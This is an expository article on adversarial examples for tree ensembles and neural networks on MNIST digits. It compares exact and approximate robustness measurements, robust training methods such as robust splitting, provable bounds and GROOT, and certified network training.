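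In each round, Devos and colleagues mixed 500 adversarial examples with up to 2,500 normal ones, ranked them by score, and measured the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). The leaf score did better overall than four alternatives, and its AUC stayed stable across the three sizes of change for XGBoost, random forests and robustly trained forests. The AUC values appear only in plots. Uncertainty worked well for the nearest adversarial examples but usually worse for larger changes, and two general-purpose anomaly detectors did poorly in most cases. Computing the leaf score takes only about 0.02 milliseconds per digit.

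Even with a good ranking, someone must choose the limit for rejecting images, which Devos and colleagues say may be difficult in practice. A low limit catches more attacks but also rejects unusual handwriting. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a limit that rejects 5% of normal digits would reject about 50 of them for every attack it could catch.

The larger uncertainty is how the detector would fare against an attacker who knows about it. All the adversarial examples in these tests came from a search that ignored the leaf score, and Devos and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inspire new attacks. Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method would need little alteration for this. For a stored example $r$ that reaches leaf $r_k$ in tree $k$, the attacker can use the method's 0-or-1 leaf variables to add the constraint

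$$K - \sum_{k=1}^{K} l_{k,r_k} \le t,$$

where $t$ is the detector's limit. The left side is the number of trees in which the two images reach different leaves. Solving the program for several stored examples of the wrong digit, and keeping the smallest change, would give an adversarial example that the detector accepts. The extra constraint can only make that change larger or leave it the same size. If it typically grew from a few grey levels to a hundred, the detector would be a real obstacle, because a person could see the alteration.

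## Are forests more fragile than neural networks on digits?

Naturally trained forests and boosted trees change their answers on digits after smaller alterations to the image than naturally trained neural networks do. The most direct evidence is a 2016 benchmark that tested both kinds of model on the same images. Its distances are exact for the trees but only approximate for the neural network, so the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. Later tests of networks also suggest that the tree models are more fragile.

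### The 2016 benchmark

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers on MNIST 2-6:

| Model | Design | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80 trees, up to 22 questions on a path | 0.20% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, up to 4 questions on a path | 0.25% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ1 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, ℓ2 penalty | one weight per pixel | 1.5% | exact |
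| CPM | 30 linear classifiers for each digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | three layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | approximate |
| Gaussian-kernel support vector machine | similarity to stored training images | 0.25% | approximate |

The two linear models compute a weighted sum of the pixels. During training, one penalises the absolute values of the weights (ℓ1) and the other penalises their squares (ℓ2). The Convex Polytope Machine (CPM) has thirty linear classifiers for each digit. It takes the highest score from each set and picks the digit with the higher score. The kernel machine measures the similarity between an image $x$ and a stored image $z$ as $e^{-0.04\lVert x-z\rVert^2}$, which falls smoothly as the ℓ2 distance grows.

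Kantchelian and colleagues tuned every model on the test images, so all the error rates are slightly too low. The five best models are almost equally accurate, since 0.20% of 1,990 images is four mistakes and 0.25% is five. The researchers then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change that altered the classification under each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

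The forest and the boosted trees were the least robust models under all four measures. Changes that were negligible in ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm were enough to fool them. The kernel machine was apparently the hardest to fool, and the neural network and CPM performed very similarly despite their different designs.

The linear model with the ℓ1 penalty was clearly more fragile than the one with the ℓ2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues explain that the ℓ1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few pixels. For a linear score $f(x)$ with weights $w_j$, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest changes are

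$$\ell_1:\ \frac{|f(x)|}{\max_j |w_j|}, \qquad \ell_2:\ \frac{|f(x)|}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}, \qquad \ell_\infty:\ \frac{|f(x)|}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

Suppose the score is 0.6 and there are three pixels. With weights of 3, 0 and 0, the smallest change is 0.2 under all three measures. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, it is still 0.2 under ℓ∞, but it rises to 0.35 under ℓ2 and 0.6 under ℓ1.

### A guess that forests would do better

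The benchmark came up in an online discussion about AI safety research. One participant wrote that deep learning is not unusually susceptible to adversarial examples. Another doubted this and guessed offhand that random forests would be less susceptible than deep models, but wanted to see it tested. The same person pointed out that a forest has no flaw if the only way to fool it is to alter an image until it really looks like another digit. Someone then replied with Kantchelian and colleagues' paper and noted that the forest appears much more susceptible than the neural network in its charts.

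Forests don't meet the condition about redrawing the digit, though the condition was sensible. For the ten-digit forest described earlier, the most-altered pixel changes by an average of 2.3 grey levels, which does not turn one digit into another.

One suggestion in the same discussion was that fragility and inaccuracy are one problem, because in a space with very many dimensions even a small share of errors can lie close to most images. The writer who had guessed in favour of forests replied by comparing the inputs to a white sheet, with red spots marking those that a model gets wrong. Many tiny spots put more of the sheet close to an error than a few large ones with the same total area.

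The benchmark results are consistent with this. The forest and CPM made the same number of mistakes on the test set, and the linear models made more than seven times as many, yet the forest was easier to fool than CPM or any of the linear models.

### How much could the approximate distances matter?

Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact method for the neural network or the kernel machine. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. For ℓ0, they changed one pixel at a time and tried a grid of values for each. The distances for these two models are therefore upper bounds.

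This doesn't affect the comparison with CPM or the linear models, whose distances are exact. The tree ensembles were therefore more fragile than at least one equally accurate classifier, whatever the network's true distances are.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far a good attack overshoots the smallest change to an image that changes a network's classification. They searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change by binary search with Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks. In the 38 cases where it finished on a naturally trained MNIST network, the smallest change was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller.

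The older search in the 2016 benchmark may have overshot by more. Kantchelian and colleagues give their distances only as box plots, so it is hard to say how large an error would change the ranking. A 12% overshoot would matter only if the network and the trees were nearly tied. The kernel machine's first place is less certain, because nobody in these studies has checked its distances exactly.

The choice of network also limits the result. The network had only 150 hidden units and, unlike most image classifiers, was not convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever the stroke appears. A larger or convolutional network might do better or worse.

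### Exact distances for ordinary networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compute exact results for networks with the same kind of program that Kantchelian and colleagues use for trees. Their networks consist mainly of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. One 0-or-1 variable $a$ and four constraints then describe its output $y$ exactly:

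$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a.$$

If $a = 1$, the constraints force $y = z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$. A unit whose input can't change sign within the permitted distance needs no such variable. In one robustly trained network with 4,804 units, about 121 units per image needed one for changes of up to 0.1, and the calculation took 3.5 seconds. In a network of the same design that was trained for robustness in a different way, about 546 units needed one, and the calculation took 136 seconds.

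Exact minima are even harder to compute for naturally trained networks. Reluplex finished only 38 of Carlini and colleagues' 90 cases on the natural network, compared with 81 on a robustly trained version. The natural networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minima had 40 or 60 hidden units.

Carlini and colleagues' natural network was also small, with three layers of 24 units and an accuracy of 97% on all ten digits. They took ten images and tried to turn each one into the nine other digits. They found the exact minimum ℓ∞ change in 38 of these 90 cases, and it averaged 0.038, or about 10 grey levels. Those 38 cases were easier than the rest, since the attack's changes averaged 0.042 on them and 0.063 over all 90. When the smallest change found in each unfinished case is included, the average over all 90 was 0.061, or about 16 levels.

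By comparison, the exact averages for Zhang and colleagues' naturally trained ten-digit models were 0.009 for the forest and 0.014 for the boosted trees. These averages are not directly comparable with the network's, because they use the easiest of the nine wrong digits for each image, while Carlini and colleagues averaged over chosen targets. The network's average for the easiest wrong digit must be below 0.061, but the published averages don't show how far below.

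The exact average of 0.121 for forests on MNIST 2-6 is no fairer a comparison, since those forests had to distinguish only two digits.

### A convolutional network against ten-digit trees

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) give a better comparison in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained a small convolutional network on all ten digits, without adversarial examples, and it reached 98.63% accuracy. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, counting any wrong digit as a success.

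The trees' average minimums are so low that few images can withstand a large change. The forest's average is 0.009, so at most 0.009/0.05 = 18% of images can have a minimum of 0.05 or more. The table compares these limits with the network's accuracy under attack.

| Largest change to any pixel | Forest, at most | Boosted trees, at most | Convolutional network under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (5 levels) | 45% | 70% | 97.58% |
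| 0.05 (13 levels) | 18% | 28% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 (26 levels) | 9% | 14% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 (38 levels) | 6% | 9% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 (76 levels) | 3% | 5% | 0.41% |

The network's percentages are also upper limits, because PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. But for the network to fall to the forest's limit at 0.05, PGD would need to have missed them on about three quarters of all test images. Among the MNIST networks for which Tjeng and colleagues obtained complete exact results, PGD missed them on at most about 10% of test images. It missed them more often when the smallest change that produced an adversarial example was close to the permitted limit, and seldom when that change was much smaller.

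The tree averages come from only 50 or 100 images, and the forest was much less accurate than the network. But the boosted model was almost as accurate as the network, and its limits are still far lower for changes of up to 0.10.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's results for small forests also suggest that forests are more fragile. Changes of one grey level within a small window lowered those forests' accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, while the convolutional network lost only about one point when PGD could change every pixel by five levels.

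At 0.30, the difference disappears. The natural network gets almost everything wrong, and natural trees cannot do much better. The trees are therefore more fragile only to small changes, which people are least likely to notice.

### What verifiers can prove about ordinary networks

For naturally trained networks, the proven lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example are much smaller than the distances attacks find. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports lower bounds two to three times smaller than the exact minimum distance on small MNIST networks. On ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances found by PGD, an attack, for both naturally and adversarially trained networks.

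PGD needed a change of between 0.10 and 0.15 to fool the convolutional network on half of the test images. Dividing the lower figure by 5 to allow for these ratios gives 0.02, or 5 grey levels, which is still above the exact averages for the ten-digit forest and boosted trees. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios come from other networks.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that proofs of robustness varied enormously between networks that should have been nearly identical. Le and Cao trained ten small convolutional networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and stopped each one at about 99.4% accuracy. They then gave a verifier five minutes on each of 100 test images to prove that no adversarial example existed within a certain ℓ∞ distance.

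| Distance | Average share of images proved safe | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The differences were not due to the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations above 96%.

Five minutes is often too short to complete a proof for a natural network, so these percentages don't show that networks are as fragile as forests. Le and Cao also normalised the images before training, so their distances may not be on the scale from 0 to 1. If they divided by the spread of the pixel values, as is common, 0.007 would be about half a grey level.

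The 2016 benchmark included only one forest and one neural network. If actual robustness varies between training runs as much as proven robustness does, a single pair is weak evidence about the two types of model. The boosted trees and the later results make it less likely that the ranking was due to chance, but nobody in these studies trained many forests and many networks on the same digits and compared the exact minimum perturbations that fool them.

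### Robustly trained networks in 2026

Researchers usually test robustly trained MNIST networks with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, or 76 grey levels. A person could see such a change, but ink reduced from 1 to 0.7 would still be darker than paper raised from 0 to 0.3.

Adversarial training attacks each training image and trains the network to classify the altered version correctly. Certified training instead calculates an upper limit on the damage any permitted change could do, and adjusts the network to lower that limit. The usual method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of possible values through each layer. Suppose a unit computes $2p - q$, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.4$, and each input may change by up to 0.1. Its normal output is 0.6, and the largest possible shift is $(2+1) \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the output must lie between 0.3 and 0.9.

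In later layers, these ranges are often too wide, because IBP ignores how units' outputs depend on each other. If one unit outputs $p$ and another outputs $-p$, their sum is always 0, but IBP adds the two ranges as if the outputs could vary separately. The simplest bound for trees is too pessimistic for a similar reason.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine the two kinds of training. They begin with an adversarially trained network, the teacher, and use it to train a second network of the same design, the student. For a training image $x$ and an altered version $x'$, the student's training tries to minimise

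$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{student}}(x')\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The first part measures how much the student's probabilities for the altered image differ from the teacher's for the original. The second part is the error that IBP can't rule out, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy with changes up to 0.3 | Type of result |
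|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training (Hummel and colleagues) | 98.63% | 0.41% | attack |
| Earlier certified training (Tjeng and colleagues) | 88.84% | 75.8–75.9% | nearly exact |
| Adversarial training (Melis and colleagues' teacher) | 99.43% | 93.83% | attack |
| Combined training (Melis and colleagues' student) | 98.85% | 93.98–94.64% | proof and attack |

The student's true accuracy under changes of up to 0.3 lies between the proved 93.98% and the 94.64% measured under attack. The teacher's is at most 93.83%, so the student is slightly more robust at this distance, but it is 0.58 percentage points less accurate on unaltered digits. The verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe for the teacher, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

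Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the four certified methods they studied have probably hit a performance barrier on MNIST. They searched automatically for the best training settings for each method, and all four reached between about 93% and 94% proved accuracy at 0.3. Plain IBP training, the oldest of them, reached 94.00%, with 98.52% accuracy on unaltered digits.

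Comparing this 94% with a naturally trained forest would mostly measure the effect of adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues measured that effect separately on their small network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both versions, adversarial training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but in seven of those cases it reduced the minimum, by 12.8% on average.

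The gap between robustly trained models seems much narrower than the gap at small distances between naturally trained ones. If 93.98% of images withstand every change of up to 0.3, the smallest change that fools the network averages at least 0.28. For the robustly trained ten-digit boosted model mentioned earlier, the average is roughly 0.27, about 19 times that of its naturally trained counterpart. The network's true average may be well above 0.28.

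## Can training make tree ensembles robust on digits?

Changing how boosted trees are trained can make them much harder to fool on MNIST. For one ten-digit model, it raised the average minimal ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool it from 3.6 grey levels to 71, while accuracy stayed at 98.0%. The evidence for random forests is more limited, and the first attempt, in 2016, made them less robust under three of the four measures.

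### Adding altered digits during boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues call their method adversarial boosting. Before growing each new tree, the program runs their fast attack on all 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s. The attack may change up to 28 pixels of an image by any amount, and pushes the model's total as far as it can towards the wrong digit. The researchers judged that changing 28 of 784 pixels is too little to redraw a 2 as a 6, so each altered image keeps its correct label. The next tree then trains on the originals and the altered copies together. Over 1,000 rounds, the program produced more than 11 million altered digits, but never trained on more than about 24,000 images at a time.

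The hardened model needed up to six questions on a path, instead of four, to reach an acceptable error rate. It then misclassified 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for the natural model. It was harder to fool than even the kernel machine under ℓ0, but under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it could be fooled by much smaller changes than the natural boosted model could.

The exact solver could not finish on the hardened model, so the distances for that model are upper bounds. The true minimum distances cannot be larger, so the losses are real, but the gain under ℓ0 is less certain.

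The choice of attack probably explains part of this. An attacker who may change 28 pixels by any amount can cross a threshold at mid-grey as easily as a threshold half a level above blank paper, so training on the altered images did not favour moving thresholds away from the pixel values. A better defence against this attacker is to rely on more pixels, so that any 28 of them matter less. But a model that relies a little on many pixels is still easy to fool by changing all of them slightly. The deeper trees can also contain up to 63 questions each, compared with 15 before, and a small change might cross any of the extra thresholds.

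Chen and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that boosting never revises a tree after growing it. Each round uses images altered to fool the current model, so only the later trees learn from attacks on a nearly finished model. The first few trees remain in the ensemble with their weaknesses. Adversarial training of a neural network doesn't have this problem, because every step can adjust the whole network.

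An experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein helps separate the two explanations. They also added altered images at every round, but used an ℓ∞ attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the same limit they used in testing. They measured worst-case error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong after the most damaging permitted change. On MNIST 2-6 it fell from 89.6% to 15.1%, although the error on unaltered images rose from 0.4% to 2.3%.

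So adversarial boosting can work under ℓ∞ when the training attack matches the test attack, and the mismatch probably caused much of the trouble in 2016. Chen and colleagues' argument may explain some of the remaining weakness. Andriushchenko and Hein's adversarially trained model still had many thresholds close to 0 and 1, and the version that did best on held-out training images had only six trees. They suggest that adversarial training may not suit models that grow one tree at a time.

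### Choosing thresholds for the worst case

Robust splitting, the method of Chen and colleagues, creates no altered images. It changes how the program scores each possible question, starting with the first tree. For a given pixel and threshold, the training images within a distance ε of the threshold are ambiguous, because an attacker who can move the pixel by ε can put them on either side. All the other images stay where they are. If $S$ is the usual score of a split, the robust score is

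$$RS = \min_{\text{shifts of at most } \epsilon} S(\text{left part},\ \text{right part}),$$

and the program picks the pixel and threshold with the highest robust score.

In the earlier example of five 4s and five 9s, natural training chooses the first pixel. A cut at 2.5 there separates the digits perfectly, but all ten images lie within 2.5 levels of it. If ε is 0.3, or 76 levels, an attacker can move all ten to one side of the cut, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. At the second pixel, every image is 107.5 levels from the cut, so the score stays at 0.33. Robust splitting therefore chooses the second pixel, even though it misplaces one 9.

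In Chen and colleagues' example of ten points in a plane, robust training replaces the split that has an accuracy of 0.8 with one that keeps an accuracy of 0.7 under attack.

The exact robust score takes a lot of computation. Each ambiguous image can end up on the left or the right, so 20 ambiguous images have about a million possible arrangements, and the program would have to repeat the search for every pixel and threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases and keep the lowest score.

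The next table applies this to twelve images, using the Gini score for simplicity. Two 4s are safely to the left of the threshold and two 9s are safely to the right. The other eight images are ambiguous because they lie close to the threshold, with four 4s just to its left and four 9s just to its right.

| Arrangement | Left part | Right part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image moves | six 4s | six 9s | 0.50 |
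| All eight go right | two 4s | four 4s, six 9s | 0.10 |
| All eight go left | six 4s, four 9s | two 9s | 0.10 |
| The eight swap sides | two 4s, four 9s | four 4s, two 9s | 0.06 |
| True worst case | two 4s, two 9s | four 4s, four 9s | 0 |

The score is lowest when both parts contain the same mixture of digits, and none of the four cases produces that here. The approximation can therefore rate a split too highly, and a model trained this way has no guarantee of robustness. But the approximation takes little computation and requires only a small change to XGBoost's split-scoring code. For single trees, Chen and colleagues use a slower procedure that searches for the even mixture directly.

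### What robust splitting achieves

Zhang and colleagues computed exact minima for boosted models that Chen and colleagues had trained both naturally and robustly. The digit models used an ε of 0.3, and the Fashion-MNIST model used 0.1. Each cell gives the average minimum for the natural model, then for the robust one.

| Measure | Ten digits | MNIST 2-6 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.014 → 0.278 (20 times) | 0.065 → 0.317 (4.9 times) | 0.013 → 0.078 (6 times) |
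| ℓ2 | 0.043 → 0.701 (16 times) | 0.183 → 0.803 (4.4 times) | 0.049 → 0.251 (5.1 times) |
| ℓ1 | 0.207 → 1.72 (8 times) | 0.568 → 1.78 (3.1 times) | 0.181 → 0.720 (4 times) |

The ℓ∞ averages for ten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and all the ℓ1 averages, come from 50 images each. On a larger sample of digits, the robust ten-digit model's ℓ∞ average was slightly lower, at 0.270.

Robust training barely reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that the natural and robust models both classify 98.0% of test images correctly on the ten-digit task and 90.3% on the clothing task. For MNIST 2-6, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%, but the robust model had up to six questions on a path, compared with four for the natural model.

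The improvement factor is four times as large for ten digits as for MNIST 2-6, mainly because the natural ten-digit model was fragile. The two robust models have similar averages, at 71 and 81 grey levels. Both are near the ε of 0.3 used in training, so the choice of ε seems to matter more here than the number of digits.

Robustness also improved under ℓ1 and ℓ2, although the training considered only ℓ∞. This is the opposite of what happened with adversarial boosting. When a threshold moves from just above blank paper to mid-grey, a larger change is needed to cross it under all three measures. The move makes no difference under ℓ0, because crossing the threshold still takes one changed pixel.

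Chen and colleagues' results for smaller ensembles support their argument about the first trees. With 20 trees per digit, the robust model was already 96.4% accurate, and the changes that their attack found averaged 0.330, compared with 0.033 for the natural model. With all 200 trees per digit, the robust model was 98.0% accurate and the changes averaged 0.373. These averages are upper bounds, but the tenfold gap between the two kinds of training appears near the start of boosting.

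For random forests, Chen and colleagues report digit results only for MNIST 2-6. With robust splitting, the exact average for their 1,000-tree forest rose from 0.121 to 0.341, or 31 to 87 levels, and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.6%. The robust forest's trees had up to six questions on a path and the natural forest's had up to four, so the two forests differ in depth as well as in how splits were scored. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained a robust counterpart of the natural ten-digit forest, the most fragile model in the earlier comparisons.

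Chen and colleagues found that growing simpler trees in the ordinary way did not give the same benefit on the ten-digit task. They tried several depths and numbers of trees, and at every depth their attack fooled the ordinary ensembles with far smaller changes than it needed to fool the robust model. Small ensembles of shallow trees also lost accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Hein's exact results for decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, are stronger evidence because a tree can't be any shallower. On MNIST 2-6, naturally trained boosted stumps had a worst-case error of 99.9% for changes of up to 0.3, compared with 13.9% for stumps trained with robust splitting. A threshold half a level above blank paper is as easy to cross in a stump as in a deep tree.

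### Training with a provable bound

Andriushchenko and Hein train trees to lower a limit on the damage that an attacker can do. It is the simple limit described earlier for verifiers, the sum of the most harmful reachable leaf value in each tree. If $y$ is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, the worst-case margin of an image $x$ is at least

$$\tilde G(x, y) = \sum_{t} \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, f_t(x+\delta).$$

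Here $f_t$ is the output of tree $t$ and $\delta$ is the change to the image. As before, the sum can be lower than the true worst case, but if it is positive, no change of up to ε can alter the answer.

Training adds trees one at a time to reduce the sum of $e^{-\tilde G}$ over all the training images, where $\tilde G$ is an image's guaranteed margin. Suppose an image has a guaranteed margin of 0.4, and a new question would add 0.3 on one side of its threshold and subtract 0.2 on the other. If the image is on the side that adds 0.3 and more than ε from the threshold, its margin rises to 0.7 and its penalty is $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.50. If it is within ε of the threshold, the program uses the worst case and subtracts 0.2, so the margin falls to 0.2 and the penalty is about 0.82.

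For a given pixel and threshold, finding the best two leaf values is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The program still grows each tree greedily, one question at a time. It then prunes the tree from the leaves upwards so that every new tree lowers the total penalty. The main drawback is time, which in the worst case grows with the square of the number of training images.

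The calculation can be exact for stumps because each stump tests only one pixel. The program can group the stumps by pixel, find the most harmful permitted value for each pixel separately, and add up the results, since changing one pixel doesn't affect the other groups. Attacking tree ensembles is NP-complete in general, but the proof uses trees that test three pixels each, so it doesn't apply to stumps.

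Andriushchenko and Hein compared four ways of training boosted trees with at most four questions on a path. The worst-case errors are exact values for input changes of up to 0.3.

| Training | 2-6: ordinary error | 2-6: worst-case error | 1-5: ordinary error | 1-5: worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.4% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 90.7% |
| Adversarial (ℓ∞) | 2.3% | 15.1% | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Robust splitting | 0.5% | 6.9% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
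| Provable bound | 0.7% | 3.8% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

For all ten digits, the worst-case error was 12.5% with the provable bound and 31.2% with robust splitting, and the ordinary errors were 2.7% and 2.0% respectively. This comparison is less even than the two-digit ones, because Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 30 questions on a path and also trained on copies of the digits shifted by one pixel, while Chen and colleagues allowed at most eight. On the two-digit tasks, where the depth was the same, the provable bound roughly halved the worst-case error.

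In 2019, a worst-case error of 12.5% was lower than that of several convolutional networks with proofs of robustness. The best certified networks of 2026 have about half that error at the same distance.

The bound is also useful for checking a finished model. For the ten-digit model, it shows that the worst-case error is at most 15.8%, and computing it for the whole test set took 4.6 seconds. Computing the exact worst-case error, 12.5%, took 5.5 days. The bound is close to the exact error partly because training reduced the bound directly. For the natural MNIST 2-6 model, the bound is 100%, which is useless.

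Most of the adversarial examples that Andriushchenko and Hein show for their robust two-digit models have sizes of 0.303 to 0.305, barely above the limit the models were trained to resist. The changed pixels are mostly where one would expect ink from the other digit, but the images don't look like a gradual transition between the two, and a person would still read the original digit.

### Faster methods and newer tests

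Later work has mostly tried to make robust training faster or more flexible. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two important methods, TREANT and GROOT, both from 2020. TREANT lets the user write rules for what an attacker can do, and it can optimise many different scores, but it is slow because it runs an iterative solver for each split. GROOT uses the worst-case Gini index and lets the user limit how far each feature may move.

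Vos and Verwer present GROOT in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020). They found a formula for the worst-case Gini index, so GROOT doesn't have to search through arrangements or rely on four representative cases. In the example with twelve images, the worst case is the even mixture, with a score of 0. Training time grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ training images, as it does for ordinary trees. GROOT trained in seconds and was about as robust as TREANT.

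In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods on six datasets, none of them images. For each dataset, they looked for a perturbation size that would fool an ordinary forest on about a tenth of the inputs it classified correctly. They then tuned every method for both ordinary and worst-case accuracy. The table shows results for six of the methods on Ionosphere, a dataset of 351 radar measurements.

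| Method | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s |
| GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s |
| Forest with robust splitting | 94% | 88% | 0.28 s |
| TREANT forest | 91% | 88% | 2,905 s |
| Boosted stumps with a provable bound | 92% | 90% | 36.4 s |
| Boosted trees with robust splitting | 91% | 80% | 0.29 s |

The test set has only about 70 examples, so a difference of two or three percentage points is one or two examples. The differences in training time are much clearer. Across the six datasets, Gerlach and colleagues conclude that GROOT forests and forests with robust splitting offer the best robustness for the time they take to train.

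However, verifying the forests that those two methods produced took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and boosted trees were usually quicker to verify. This matters when someone tunes a model for robustness, because they have to verify each candidate as well as train it.

Boosted trees with robust splitting gained little in these tests, and Gerlach and colleagues are unsure why. On three of the datasets, an ordinary forest with well-chosen settings was about as robust as the specially trained ones. They also warn that a model can look robust by nearly always predicting the most common class, because an attacker can rarely change its prediction. This would be obvious on MNIST, where always predicting the same digit is right only about one time in ten.

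*Trustworthy Tree-based Machine Learning by MoS2 Flash-based Analog CAM* (2025) changes the trees' threshold tests instead of the scoring, using soft trees implemented in analog memory hardware. A soft tree blends the answers of both branches, with weights that shift gradually as the pixel's value passes the threshold. Ordinary and soft forests of 50 trees both classified more than 96% of MNIST digits correctly, and the soft trees resisted adversarial attacks better as their depth increased. The width of the blended zone must matter a lot, since a soft threshold just above the value of blank paper would behave almost like a hard one if its zone were only one gray level wide. The exact method for ordinary trees can't measure the benefit, because it relies on regions of constant output, which soft trees don't have.

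### Why MNIST suits these methods

ℓ∞ robustness is unusually easy to achieve on MNIST because more than 80% of pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, pixels that start at 0 stay at or below 0.3, and pixels that start at 1 stay at or above 0.7. The attacker therefore can't change the result of a tree split that compares one of these pixels with a threshold of 0.5. Only grey pixels, with original values between 0.2 and 0.8, can cross that threshold.

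Thresholds close to 0 or 1 in naturally trained trees separate blank from inked pixels about as well as a threshold at 0.5 would, but a very small change can push a pixel across them. Robust training can often keep a split on the same pixel and move its threshold to between 0.3 and 0.7, as in the models of Andriushchenko and Hein, which helps explain why accuracy hardly falls. The trees then treat the image much as if it had first been converted to pure black and white.

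This doesn't work for images with more greys. If a pixel's values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 60% of the images would have a value within 0.3 of a threshold at 0.5, and 20% would have one within 0.1. Moving the threshold would only change which images were at risk.

Clothing images are greyer than digits, and the gains on Fashion-MNIST are smaller, as the earlier table shows: 6 times under ℓ∞ and 5.1 times under ℓ2, against 20 and 16 for ten digits. Part of this comes from the smaller ε. A model trained for changes of up to 0.1 has little reason to withstand 0.3, and the robust clothing model's average of 0.078 is not far below its target. But even at 0.1 the worst-case error was 65.1% with robust splitting and 23.2% with the provable bound. (Andriushchenko and Hein measured an ordinary error of 14.4% for Chen and colleagues' clothing model, whereas Chen and colleagues' own accuracy figure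 implies 9.7%, so the first of these worst-case errors may be too high.)

The benefit shrinks further on colour photographs. Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to tell 30 from 70 on speed-limit signs, allowing changes of up to 8 grey levels. The provable bound reduced the worst-case error only from 31.4% to 20.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, their robust trees misclassified 58.5% of unaltered images and 74.7% in the worst case under the same limit.

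Even on MNIST, where training improved ℓ∞ robustness, changes with a small ℓ2 size can still fool the robust model. Its average minimum adversarial change on the ten-digit task has an ℓ2 size of 0.701. This is 16 times the natural model's average, but less than the ℓ2 size of 1 for turning a single pixel from white to black. Changing six pixels by 73 grey levels each would also give an ℓ2 size of about 0.701. A person could see six such grey specks on a digit but would have no trouble reading it.

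## What do the cases show about image classifiers that are not neural networks?

Tree ensembles have no layers or usable gradients but still have adversarial examples, so features specific to neural networks can't be the whole cause. Robust training made boosted trees much harder to fool, though, and classifiers that compare whole images with stored ones also seem to resist attacks fairly well on digits. Researchers have proposed four general explanations of adversarial examples, mostly with neural networks in mind, and trees are a useful test of each.

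### Linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every pixel by ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the score then shifts by

$$\epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and a change of one grey level, the shift is 3.07$m$, as much as turning three average pixels from white to black. The paper argues that networks behave in nearly the same way, because their designers keep them close to linear to make training easier.

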